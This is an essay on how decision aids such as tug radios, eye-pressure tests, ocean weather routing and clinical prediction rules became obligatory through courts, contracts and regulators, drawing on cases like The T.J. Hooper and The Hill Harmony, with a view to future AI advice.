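# How fast decision aids became obligatory, and what that suggests about deferring to AI

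## How a decision aid becomes obligatory

A decision aid is a tool, rule or service that gives a person a recommendation, score or warning to act on. Examples include storm forecasts for ships' masters, credit scores for loan officers and alarms that warn pilots of other aircraft. (Leaflets that help patients choose a treatment are also called decision aids, but they are a different subject.) Most of the aids covered here were optional at first, but a professional could later lose a lawsuit, a licence or a customer for ignoring some of them. Advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become obligatory in the same way, and the older aids give some evidence of how long that takes.

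Deferring to a decision aid means following its advice when one's own judgment differs, and overriding it means following one's own judgment instead. A doctor who agrees with a computer's diagnosis and treats the patient accordingly has not deferred, so an obligation to defer affects what people do only when they disagree with the aid.

### Having, consulting, following

Three obligations can exist separately, though people often confuse them. One is a duty to have, which means possessing the aid or making it available. Ships' radios are an early example. According to the federal judge Coxe in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* (1931), the American statute in force in 1928 required radios on steamers carrying fifty or more people, except on short routes.

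A duty to consult is an obligation to look at what the aid shows before deciding. The international collision regulations of 1972 require ships to make proper use of radar "if fitted and operational", so an officer who never looks at a working set breaks the rule, but a ship without radar does not. A duty to follow is an obligation to act on the aid's advice unless there is a reason that others will accept. For example, airline pilots must obey a collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

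Someone required only to consult a decision aid still makes the decision, but someone required to follow it decides only when to make an exception, and must defend each exception afterwards.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. In English law, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), the claimant must prove both breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, and courts measure breach against a reasonably competent person doing the same activity. Special knowledge can raise this benchmark, called the standard of care, but inexperience does not lower it.

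Someone has to show that the lack of a decision aid caused the loss. If a ship lacked a forecast, that means showing that the forecast would have changed what the master did, and that this would have prevented the loss.

The best-known account of breach comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). A barge full of flour broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the man in charge of the barge had left 21 hours before it broke loose. Hand reasoned that omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the loss if it happens (L). He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded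 wartime harbour, so the owner had to bear part of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether custom should decide the matter at night.

Suppose a tug owner is deciding whether to buy a radio that costs $80 a year (all figures here are invented). Without forecasts, the tug has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing a barge and cargo worth $40,000, an expected loss of $400. If the tug shelters at every bad forecast, the chance falls to 1 in 400 and the expected loss to $100. The radio therefore cuts the expected loss by $300 a year for $80, so going without one looks negligent.

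But sheltering costs money too. Suppose that obeying every forecast of bad weather means five needless stops a year at $50 each. The burden is now $330, which is more than the $300 saved. Now suppose the master weighs each forecast against his barometer and the sky, so that he makes only two needless stops and the chance of a loss falls to 1 in 250. The burden is $180 and the saving is $240. On these figures, the owner should buy the set and the master should listen to it, but he should not obey every forecast. False alarms can therefore make a duty to follow forecasts fail Hand's test even when a duty to consult them passes.

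Judges rarely have numbers like these. Berz describes the English counterpart, which also weighs the social value of the defendant's activity, as a framework for judgment rather than a formula.

### Custom, and the tugs without radios

Judges do have evidence of custom, meaning what most members of a trade or profession actually do. Witnesses can testify to it, and people can know it in advance. But Berz, drawing on the legal scholars Gideon Parchomowsky and Alex Stein, identifies a weakness. If custom alone defines care, anyone who adopts a better method risks liability when something goes wrong, while anyone who keeps to the old method is safe. A new decision aid would have to become customary before courts could expect people to use it, but the risk of liability would discourage people from adopting it.

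*The T.J. Hooper* is the case lawyers cite against letting custom decide. On 7 March 1928 six tugs, each towing three barges of coal, left the Virginia Capes for the north. Four sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater the next day. The T.J. Hooper and the Montrose passed it about midnight in fair weather. On 9 March a gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and each lost the last barge in its tow, though the barges' crews survived.

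A naval station at Arlington broadcast government weather forecasts twice a day. Three of the masters who sheltered testified that they had heard radio reports of strengthening easterly winds, and two of them added that seeing other tugs turn in had helped them decide. The master of the fourth tug did not testify. The master's own radio on the T.J. Hooper was practically useless, and the home-made set on the Montrose did not work properly either. The Montrose's master said he would certainly have sheltered had he heard the reports. The Hooper's master said "quite likely", then qualified it. Those admissions were much of the evidence for causation.

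The owners of the coal and the barges sued. The tugs' owner replied that no law required a tug to carry a radio receiver, which was true of statutes. In 1931 Judge Coxe nevertheless held the tugs unseaworthy, relying largely on custom. A tug master had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe thought the practice was almost universal.

The tugs' owner appealed and lost again in 1932, but on a different view of the facts. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, found that owners did not generally equip their tugs with radios. "One line alone did it", he wrote, and the rest relied on their crews. The two findings can be reconciled, because Coxe counted the sets on board, many of which belonged to the masters, while Hand asked who supplied them. Whether most of the trade had adopted the radio by 1928 depends on whether one counts every set on board or only those the owners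 supplied.

Hand then had to explain why an owner should be liable for lacking something most owners did not provide. An adequate radio set was cheap and reasonably reliable if someone maintained it, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could hardly manoeuvre in a storm. Hand used the same factors in the formula he set out fifteen years later. He also held that following custom was not always a defence, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and some precautions matter so much that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

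People remember that last phrase, but it went further than the case needed. Some tugs did have radios, and Hand said that where some had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack. The case therefore decided that a court may side with a careful minority. The duty at issue was to have a radio. As for acting on the forecasts, Hand said only that a prudent master who heard the evening one would have sheltered, and he had evidence that four tugs had done so after a milder forecast.

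### Medicine and the eye-pressure test

Courts have usually treated doctors differently from tug owners. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, explains that under the traditional American rule the custom of the profession sets the standard of care, so a doctor who follows it is not negligent. The argument is that lay people cannot judge technical medical choices, and judges also seem to have assumed that medical custom, unlike business custom, was shaped by concern for patients rather than profit. A jury could reject the custom only if expert witnesses criticised it or if the carelessness was plain to anyone, as when surgeons left sponges inside a patient.

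*Helling v. Carey* did not obviously fit either. Barbara Helling first saw two eye specialists in Washington State in 1959, and from 1963 she went back repeatedly with complaints they attributed to her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve, usually with few early symptoms. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. The doctor thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one person in 25,000 in that group had the disease, compared with two or three in a hundred older people. The jury found for the doctors.

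The state's Supreme Court reversed the result. Hunter (1974), in *Helling v. Carey*, quoted Hand's words from the tug case and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving only the amount of damages for a new trial. He reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and that a patient under 40 was entitled to the same protection as an older one. Justice Utter agreed with the outcome but doubted that negligence was the right label, because the doctors had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed. He thought the court was choosing whether an innocent patient or a reasonable doctor should bear the loss, which is close to imposing strict liability (liability without fault).

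Hunter did no calculation, but the testimony gave a rate of one case in 25,000. If a test costs $5, finding each case costs $125,000, which could well be worth paying to save someone's sight. But this assumes that a single test is enough, never misses a case and never gives a false alarm. If 2 per cent of healthy patients had a high reading, about 500 people would need further examination for every true case. Peizer criticized the decision because raised pressure does not always mean glaucoma, low pressure does not rule it out, and the instrument can scratch the eye. He also listed many other simple, cheap tests that could become compulsory by the same reasoning. The case is a reason to doubt that courts should do Hand's calculation themselves, since the judges overrode a whole specialty based on an account of the test that specialists later disputed.

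The following year, in 1975, the legislature required a patient who sues to prove that the doctor failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". A House committee report named *Helling* as the reason for the bill, but the statute did not end the *Helling* rule. In *Gates v. Jensen*, another case of missed glaucoma, Horowitz (1979) noted that the original bill had referred to the skill that other doctors practised, while the final text said "possessed". The rule survived because eye specialists possessed the skill to run the extra tests, even if they did not customarily run them. Two dissenting judges thought the ruling flatly contradicted what the legislature had required.

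A companion statute, *RCW 7.70.040* in the Washington Revised Code (2005), holds doctors to the standard of a "reasonably prudent health care provider". Andersen (1986), in *Watson v. Hockett*, citing a 1983 decision, wrote that the 1975 legislation had replaced the standard expected by the medical profession with the one expected by society, and that actual practice was now relevant but not necessarily decisive evidence. The legislature had meant to restore custom, but on the court's reading it had reduced custom's weight. The "reasonably prudent" wording was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

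### The English tests and the American restatement

English courts reached a middle position by another route. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors differed on whether to use these, and the court found no negligence because a doctor meets the standard of care by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997), which concerned a failure to intubate a child who died, added that this opinion must have a logical basis, though the defendant won that case too.

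*Bolam* can protect a doctor who follows a responsible minority rather than majority custom, so one who declines a new aid will usually be safe as long as some responsible colleagues also decline it and can say why. But Berz notes that courts have used *Bolitho* to question the non-use of available diagnostic technology, where even a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to refer the patient. She also describes how English judges rely on clinical guidelines. Following one is strong evidence of reasonable practice, and a court may find a breach where a doctor departs from established protocol without explanation. This is already close to a duty to follow a decision aid, in this case the guideline.

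In the United States the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes "restatements", organized accounts of the common law that courts can adopt. Its members approved the first one on medical malpractice in May 2024. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, read it as a move from customary practice towards reasonable care, though prevailing practice still counts. The central section, reproduced by the Healthcare Perspectives Blog, defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers". As in Washington, the word "regarded" may matter a great deal, because doctors can regard something as competent care before most of them do it. Markus points out in a summary for doctors that the restatement does not directly change any state's law.

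### Enforcers other than courts

Courts are slow. A judge can penalise someone for refusing a decision aid only after a loss, a lawsuit and proof that the refusal caused the loss. The ruling then applies to past conduct, so the tug owner learned only in 1931 what he should have bought before March 1928. Besides courts, there are three other enforcers, meaning parties that penalise refusal.

A regulator can require an aid before anything goes wrong, as Congress did with radios on passenger steamers, and can set the date and the exceptions in advance. A profession can write an aid into its guidelines, examinations and disciplinary rules. Under *Bolam*, or any rule based on custom, what the profession accepts also largely determines what a judge will accept. A buyer or contract partner can make an aid obligatory without a rule or an injury, and without convincing anyone that it works. If a coal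 merchant hires only tugs with radios, every owner who wants his business has to fit one.

### Five dates

Comparing aids across such different settings requires the same dates for each:

- **First use:** when practitioners first used the aid in ordinary work.
- **First controlled evidence:** when someone first compared results with the aid against results without it, under conditions that made the comparison fair.
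- **Majority use:** when more than half of the relevant people or firms used it.
- **Expected use:** when a regulator, professional body, court or major buyer first treated using it as the normal standard.
- **Penalised refusal:** when an enforcer first made someone pay, in money, standing or lost business, for not having, consulting or following it.

A case is censored if the aid has not yet become obligatory, so it gives only a minimum waiting time. A reversal occurs when people have come to expect an aid's use, but the obligation later weakens or ends, or the aid is abandoned.

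The tug radios show how uncertain these dates can be. Tugs first used radios before March 1928, but the exact year is uncertain. Nobody produced controlled evidence, unless one counts the comparison between four tugs that sheltered and two that did not. Most tugs had radios by 1928 according to testimony about the sets aboard, but not if only sets supplied by owners count. Using a radio became expected, and refusing to use one was penalised, only with Coxe's ruling in 1931, three years after the voyage.

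In 1974, the Washington court penalised doctors for not giving a routine eye-pressure test to a patient under 40. At the time, most doctors did not routinely test patients that young, and the profession did not expect them to. The dates of the test's first routine use in this age group and of the first controlled evidence for it are uncertain.

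## Weather routing at sea, 1950s to 2026

The tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* lacked working radios, so their masters missed a forecast. A weather routing service goes beyond forecasting. A company or naval office ashore sends the ship's master a recommended track across the ocean. The master may read the advice and still prefer his own route. The master of the Hill Harmony did that twice in 1994, and the resulting dispute reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

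### How a service chooses a track

The shortest line between two ports on a globe is an arc of a great circle. Between Vancouver and Japan it runs far to the north, where winter storms are common. A rhumb line, which keeps one compass bearing, is longer but runs farther south. A ship may travel more slowly on the great circle, because waves reduce the thrust of its propeller and increase its drag.

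According to *Weather Routing*, a chapter of the American navigation manual known as Bowditch, wave height affects a ship's performance more than anything else. A routing service therefore needs a wave forecast, which computer models derive from wind forecasts, and a speed curve, which shows how fast the ship can go in waves of each height from ahead, the side or behind. The service lays a trial track over the forecast, estimates where the ship will be every six hours, and uses the curve to find its speed in the waves expected there at that time. It calculates the passage time from these speeds. The service then compares tracks, leaving out any that exceed the wind and sea limits set for that ship and its cargo. Bleick and Faulkner (1965), in *Minimal-Time Ship Routing*, tested the mathematics on the US Navy's twice-daily wave data and found the calculations feasible.

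Suppose a ship that makes 14 knots in calm water can sail either 4,300 nautical miles by the great circle or 4,700 by a southern track (all figures here are invented). In calm seas the great circle takes 307 hours and the southern track 336. If storms slow the ship to 9 knots over 1,200 miles of the great circle, that route takes 355 hours, 19 more than the southern track. If the storms cover only 600 miles, it takes 331 hours, 5 fewer than the southern track.

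The answer can therefore depend on the size of a storm area several days ahead. *Weather Routing* describes detailed forecasts that reach three to ten days ahead, so for the end of a two-week crossing the service relies increasingly on typical weather. It keeps watching the ship and recommends diversions as the forecast changes. About a third of the ships that the US Navy routes receive some change under way, for operational or weather reasons. The master also has information that the service lacks. For example, waves about as long as the ship can strain its hull dangerously, and people on board may notice this before anyone ashore does.

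### From the Navy to the charterer

Airlines planned the fastest routes through changing winds before shipping companies did, and an airline meteorologist started commercial ship routing. According to the marine forecaster Pickhardt, Howard Kaster of United Airlines founded Pacific Weather Analysis in the 1950s, and it became Ocean Routes in 1967. The US Navy began its own routing service in 1958.

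Early evidence on weather routing concerned passage time. Hanssen and James (1960), in *Optimum Ship Routing*, reported that the US Hydrographic Office had supplied more than 1,000 routes to one authority over two years and cut the average passage by 14 hours. Such a figure depends on an estimate of how long the ships would have taken on other routes.

Evidence about safety came later. In 1983 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, recommended that governments consider encouraging their ships to use routing services on North Atlantic and North Pacific crossings. Some in the industry wanted more data first. MarineLink's *Stanford Study Shows That Oceanrouting Reduces Casualties*, published in April 1985, describes the study that followed, in which James Miller, a Stanford University statistician, examined more than 150,000 crossings of the two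 oceans between 1978 and 1982. He concluded that operators who used routing could expect at least 15 per cent fewer weather casualties (accidents to ships) than operators who did not.

Miller allowed for each ship's age, type, weight and flag, and for the ocean and season. All six mattered more than routing, although an operator can seldom change them. His method could not rule out that careful operators both bought routing and had fewer accidents for other reasons. Ocean Routes, which had an obvious interest in the result, supplied the data on the routed ships.

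Charterers often bought weather routing for ships that other people ran. Under a time charter, the charterer hires a ship and crew from the owner for a period, paying by the day and buying the fuel. An extra day at sea therefore costs the charterer money, while the risks of navigation generally fall on the owner. The master, who receives the routing company's advice, works for the owner, whose interests differ from those of the charterer paying for it. By the end of the 1990s charterers' routing instructions were "a very common occurrence", according to *Rights to Routes*, a commentary in a shipping law journal.

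### The Hill Harmony

The Hill Harmony was a bulk carrier of 24,683 tons. Whistler chartered it to Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha, which chartered it on to Tokai for part of the time. The ship was to carry cargo from Vancouver to Japan in January and February 1994, and again in April and May. Both times the charterers, on the advice of Ocean Routes, ordered the master to take the great circle route, but he took the southern rhumb line.

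His reason was heavy weather on the great circle the previous October. Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2000), a case note by a shipowners' insurer, mentions typhoons and substantial damage on that earlier voyage, but according to *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, another journal commentary, the arbitrators had only a sketchy statement from the master, who did not specify the damage.

Compared with the great circle route, the first voyage took about 7.7 days longer and covered 1,200 more miles, and the second took four days longer and covered 900 more miles. A bulk carrier making 13 knots covers 1,200 miles in less than four days, so the extra distance seems to explain only part of the first delay. The charterers put their loss in time and fuel at almost $90,000, according to *Navigation or Employment?*, and deducted it from the hire. Whistler claimed the money back in a London arbitration.

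The charters followed a standard form from the New York Produce Exchange, and no clause required anyone to follow Ocean Routes. Clause 8 required the captain to "prosecute his voyages with the utmost despatch" and placed him under the charterers' orders "as regards employment". Other terms left the owners responsible for navigation, and the charters incorporated international rules that excuse a carrier when the master makes an error in navigating the ship. The owners' liability therefore depended on whether choosing an ocean route was employment, in which case the master had to obey the charterers, or navigation, in which case the owners owed nothing even if he had chosen badly.

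A majority of the arbitrators found for the charterers. They treated the routing instructions as employment orders, which the master had to follow unless he could justify refusing, and they held that one bad voyage some months earlier did not justify his refusal. They also rejected the defence of navigational error, because the master had chosen his route before sailing and had not altered course at sea.

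Whistler appealed to the High Court, where Mr Justice Clarke reversed the award. 7KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, dates the judgment to 20 February 1998. In his view, an order to go to a port was about employment, but an order about how to get there was about navigation, like an order to pass an island on one side rather than the other. In May 1999 the Court of Appeal agreed with him on the result. It held that a master who chose a course in good faith to keep his ship out of dangerous weather was making a decision about navigation, even if he chose it in port. *Rights to Routes*, written after that ruling, warned charterers that they would be at the mercy of masters and owners unless they added a special clause to their contracts.

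The House of Lords restored the arbitrators' decision on 7 December 2000, as the Law Gazette reported. In extracts reproduced in Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001), Lord Hobhouse gave two grounds. The first was that the owners had promised utmost despatch, which obliged them to take the shortest and quickest route unless they had a good reason not to. Preferring calm water was not a good reason, because ships are built to sail safely in heavy weather. In three months 360 vessels had used the northern route, and nobody had produced evidence that any other route was usual. The owners were therefore in breach whether or not the charterers had given a valid order, so Hobhouse regarded the dispute over "employment" as academic. He still decided it, holding as his second ground that the choice of ocean route was normally a matter of employment. Lord Bingham agreed that charterers could direct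 the route between two ports, "subject to safety considerations".

The owners lost because the charterers had given an order and the master had no safety reason to refuse it. There had been no accident, and nobody found that the master had been careless. The charterers did not have to show that Ocean Routes forecast well, and on the Lords' reasoning they could have chosen the great circle without consulting the firm. The advice became binding because the charterers passed it on under the contract, whereas in *The T.J. Hooper* the court based liability on what a careful tug owner would have done.

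The facts also made the case easy for the charterers. Ocean Routes had recommended the shortest route, which hundreds of other ships were using. A harder case would be one in which a routing service sent a ship on a long detour that its master thought pointless. Bingham's words seem broad enough to cover that, but the Lords did not have to consider it. According to UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony*, a New York tribunal had reached a similar result in *Reefer Express Lines v Cool Carriers*, on facts less favourable to the charterers.

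### The master's authority over safety

The Lords left the master responsible for the ship, its crew and its cargo. He may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk the owners have not accepted, and Lord Hobhouse added that in extreme situations he must refuse.

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) protects this authority separately. Under the rule reproduced on shipinspection.eu, neither the owner, the charterer nor anyone else may stop the master from doing what he professionally judges necessary to protect lives at sea and the marine environment. A similar British rule, in the Secretary of State for Transport's *Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, came into force after the two voyages in the Hill Harmony case but before the British courts heard it.

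The convention and the Lords' ruling conflict less than they appear to. The convention forbids a charterer to stop a master from turning south for safety, but it does not settle who pays for the extra days if a tribunal later finds that safety did not require the turn. A master can therefore be free to override the advice while his employer bears the cost, and an employer who has paid once may press the next master to comply.

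The IMO addressed that pressure in *Participation of Ships in Weather Routeing Services* (2002), which it approved two years after the Lords' ruling. The background was the loss of the Derbyshire, a British bulk carrier that sank in a typhoon off Okinawa in 1980 although a routing service had advised it. A reopened British investigation concluded that the information sent to the master was not enough to help him avoid the worst of the storm. The IMO accepted that services had since improved, but said they remained largely unregulated and that some served "commercial expedience" more than safety. It recommended that services tell masters where their data came from and, where possible, how accurate it was, and that masters reply to each piece of advice with local conditions and their own preferred route. It also invited governments to encourage shipping companies to write these standards into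 their contracts with routing services.

SOLAS also requires a voyage plan that takes account of adverse weather, but a master can make one from ordinary forecasts. The closest thing to a compulsory routing service covers ice. According to *Weather Routing*, ships must use the International Ice Patrol's services during the ice season in the part of the North Atlantic it guards. Staying outside the iceberg limit is only recommended, so the convention requires ships to consult the patrol but not to follow its advice.

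### El Faro and stale information

The American cargo ship El Faro left Jacksonville for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015, thirteen years after the IMO's guidance. Its captain was relying on a decision aid when he sailed into Hurricane Joaquin. The ship sank near the Bahamas on 1 October, and all 33 people aboard died.

The captain of the El Faro favoured a weather program called the Bon Voyage System, which plotted the storm and the ship's route on one screen. *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that the program's storm data was typically six hours old when it arrived. The files went only to the captain's email, and the data aged further until he downloaded them. Meanwhile, a satellite terminal on the bridge was printing National Hurricane Center bulletins with little delay.

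At 4.45 on the last morning, the captain downloaded a weather file that had been available since 11.04 the night before. Its storm position matched a bulletin that the bridge had received almost twelve hours earlier. Less than two minutes after the download, the satellite terminal received a current bulletin. Comparing the two sources, the captain remarked on "conflicting reports as to where the center of the storm is". The third mate had already worried aloud that the program was understating the wind. During the night, the third and second mates had each called the captain to suggest a more southerly course, but he had kept to his own.

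NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) lists the captain's failure to use the most current weather information among the probable causes, along with his insufficient action to avoid the storm and his late decision to muster the crew. The investigators found that the ship was receiving enough information for him to choose a safe route, but that the company had not trained its officers effectively in the weather program or tracked the ship's position relative to the storm. gCaptain's *Amid El Faro Investigation, NTSB Issues Recommendations* reports that several insurers sued the program's supplier for $7 million, alleging that it had given delayed and misleading information.

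The captain was already consulting the program, so a duty to consult it would not have helped. He needed to notice how old its data was and to prefer the bulletins on his bridge. The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to ensure that training for senior deck officers covered what routing services can and cannot do, but it did not recommend that masters follow routing advice.

### Reasons given at the time

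A more recent London arbitration, number 11/25, concerned the evidence a master needs when he overrides a routing company. According to Lester Aldridge's *Arbitration Ruling Rejects Retrospective Weather Report in Charterparty Dispute*, the owners wanted to change the crew in Japan and asked the charterers' routing company for a route that allowed it. The company supplied one, then advised a northerly course to avoid a developing storm. The master instead took the ship through the Kanmon Strait, which he described as quicker and safer. The charterers withheld part of the hire, saying that the ship had sailed about 320 miles farther, lost 1.2 days and burned 21 more tonnes of fuel.

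The owners relied on *The Hill Harmony* and argued that the storm justified the master's choice. Six months into the dispute they produced a report in which a second routing agency preferred his route. The arbitrator gave it no weight, because the master had not relied on it when he decided and its wording was tentative. The owners had not mentioned safety when they asked for another route. The routing company's report from the time of the voyage showed that the storm would not reach the area until days after the ship had passed.

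The routing service thus supplied part of the evidence that the master had no good reason to ignore its advice. His own observations of the sea and sky might have counted as evidence too, but only if someone had recorded them at the time. A routing company already keeps such records, while a master who disagrees with its advice has to make his own.

### The five dates

Ships first used weather routing in the 1950s, or in 1958 if the Navy's service is the starting point. The first controlled evidence is Miller's study, reported in 1985, which was a statistical comparison, not an experiment.

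It is uncertain when most ships began using weather routing services. Ocean Routes alone routed more than 26,000 ships in the period Miller studied. If each was one of his 150,000 crossings, the company routed about one crossing in six, but other companies were routing ships too. The Hill Harmony evidence on 360 vessels shows that ships used the northern route, but not whether they used a routing service.

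The date when use became expected also depends on the definition. In 1983 the IMO recommended only encouraging weather routing, which is weaker than treating it as normal. Charterers were ordering masters to follow routing advice by 1994 at the latest, so 1994 is the safer date. Penalties for refusal also date from the 1994 voyages, when the charterers withheld hire, although the law was not settled until December 2000. The penalty came 36 years after the Navy's service began, and the final ruling came 42 years after. Before that ruling, English law had favoured masters who chose their own route for nearly three years from February 1998.

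These dates apply only to ships under time charter. None of the rulings described here held a master negligent for ignoring a routing service, so the wait for that kind of duty is treated as censored (not known to have ended), at 68 years or more from 1958.

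## Clinical prediction rules, 1954 to 2026

A clinical prediction rule is a formula or checklist that turns a few facts about a patient into a probability or a recommendation. Doctors could ignore most such rules without penalty, even after researchers had shown that the rules predicted better than doctors did. The exceptions are scores that officials or health services wrote into their requirements. Weather routing became binding on ships' masters because charterers paid for the ship's time and could order the master to follow the advice, but few doctors answer to anyone who gives such orders.

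### Formulas against experts

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a review of about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting how a person would behave or how an illness would turn out. In the clinical method, an expert judges the facts of the case. In the statistical method, an equation, table or simple count combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same prediction. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every study, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

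The earliest comparison of expert and statistical prediction may be a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists, who left many cases undecided, predicted success on parole slightly better than the count did but predicted failure much worse. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, school grades, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

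Grove later led a much larger review of 136 studies. He left out studies in which the formula had facts the experts lacked, and in most of those he kept, the experts had more information than the formula. He counted a win only if the gap was at least about as large as the difference between 50 and 60 per cent accuracy. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. The full version, published in 2000, counted one of the formulas' wins as a tie. The eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common, so Grove could not name a field in which experts reliably do better. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

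Formulas are more accurate than clinicians partly because people are inconsistent. In a study by Lewis Goldberg that Grove and Meehl describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments and then used it in the clinician's place. Every equation was more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the clinician's weights the same way every time.

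### Why doctors went on as before

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that clinical psychologists responded to Meehl's book with "hostility and disbelief", in a passage quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. More than forty years later, Grove and Meehl thought only a minority of practitioners accepted the finding. They blamed practitioners' fear of losing their jobs, professional pride and, above all, poor scientific training.

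Doctors may also have ignored formulas for reasons other than vanity or poor teaching. In nearly half of Grove's studies, experts and formulas were about equally accurate, so an expert who ignored the formula in those cases lost little accuracy. Grove and Meehl counted ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper, but the saving mostly goes to the hospital or whoever pays for care. Many practitioners also see no need to improve their decisions, according to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*. A psychiatrist may never learn what happened to most of the people whose future he predicted.

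Exceptions are a more serious difficulty. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday. A formula would predict that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Almost everyone accepts that this kind of override is right. However, experts find exceptions too often, and the studies suggest that on average their extra information did not help them. A doctor deciding about one patient cannot easily tell whether his override is justified.

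The studies also measured the accuracy of predictions rather than patients' outcomes. No one with the power to require the rules took up the matter. Professional custom traditionally set the standard of care for American doctors, so a doctor who relied on judgment, as his colleagues did, generally met that standard. Meehl's evidence would have had to change the custom before it could change what the law required.

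### The Ottawa ankle rules

Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa published the ankle rules in 1992. Emergency departments were X-raying most people who came in with a twisted ankle, but fewer than 15 per cent of them had a fracture. The ankle rule calls for an X-ray only if the patient has pain near the malleoli (the bony knobs on either side of the ankle) and meets at least one of these criteria:

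- tenderness along the back edge or at the tip of either malleolus;
- inability to put weight on the foot, both just after the injury and for four steps in the emergency department.

A companion rule for the middle of the foot uses the same weight-bearing test and tenderness over two particular bones.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a fracture whom the rule sends for an X-ray, and specificity is the share of people without one whom it spares. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 91 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent. An earlier review had put the sensitivity in adults at 99.4 per cent. If 150 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, the rule would miss about one of them at 99.4 per cent sensitivity and about 13 at 91 per cent.

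Most of the gap comes from two of the 15 studies, one Turkish and one Dutch, which recorded 113 of the 130 missed fractures. Without them, the pooled sensitivity is about 98 per cent. Their results may reflect a real problem, such as doctors examining ankles carelessly, but the other results suggest that the rule misses very few fractures when doctors apply it properly.

It also reduced X-rays, at least at first. In a controlled trial published in 1994, ankle X-rays fell by 28 per cent at the hospital that adopted the rules and rose by 2 per cent at the comparison hospital. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules* (Stiell, Vandemheen and Naylor, 1995) then tested the rules at eight Ontario hospitals with more than 12,000 patients. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 83 per cent to 61 per cent, and the rate of fractures discovered later did not rise. Decades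 later, a Brazilian study, *Implementation of Ottawa Ankle Rules in University Hospital Emergency Room*, also found that X-ray requests fell, by 31.8 per cent, after the whole orthopaedic team was trained.

Weaker efforts did much less. Researchers in Ontario reported in 1999 that active dissemination of the rules had no effect on practice. *Are Electronic Notifications in Imaging Order Communication Systems an Effective Means* describes a hospital that added a notification about the rules to its ordering software. The share of ankle X-ray requests that met the rules was 45.1 per cent before the change and 45.7 per cent afterwards.

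Doctors' unfamiliarity with the rules explains only part of this. In 2001, Ian Graham published a survey of emergency doctors in five countries, covering whether they knew the ankle rules and whether they used them. The review *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* combines its results with those of later surveys. The Canadian figures in the table are medians of three studies, and each of the others comes from a single survey.

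| Country | Doctors who knew the ankle rules | Doctors who said they used them |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 99% | 82% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 73% |
| United States | 96% | 31% |
| France | 69% | 31% |
| Spain | 21% | 9% |

American doctors knew the rules as well as Canadian doctors did, but far fewer used them. Reported use was probably higher than actual use, because doctors were describing their own practice. In a survey of 74 doctors in Riyadh reported by JUCM, an urgent-care journal, 70.3 per cent said they used the rules, but only 36.5 per cent applied them consistently.

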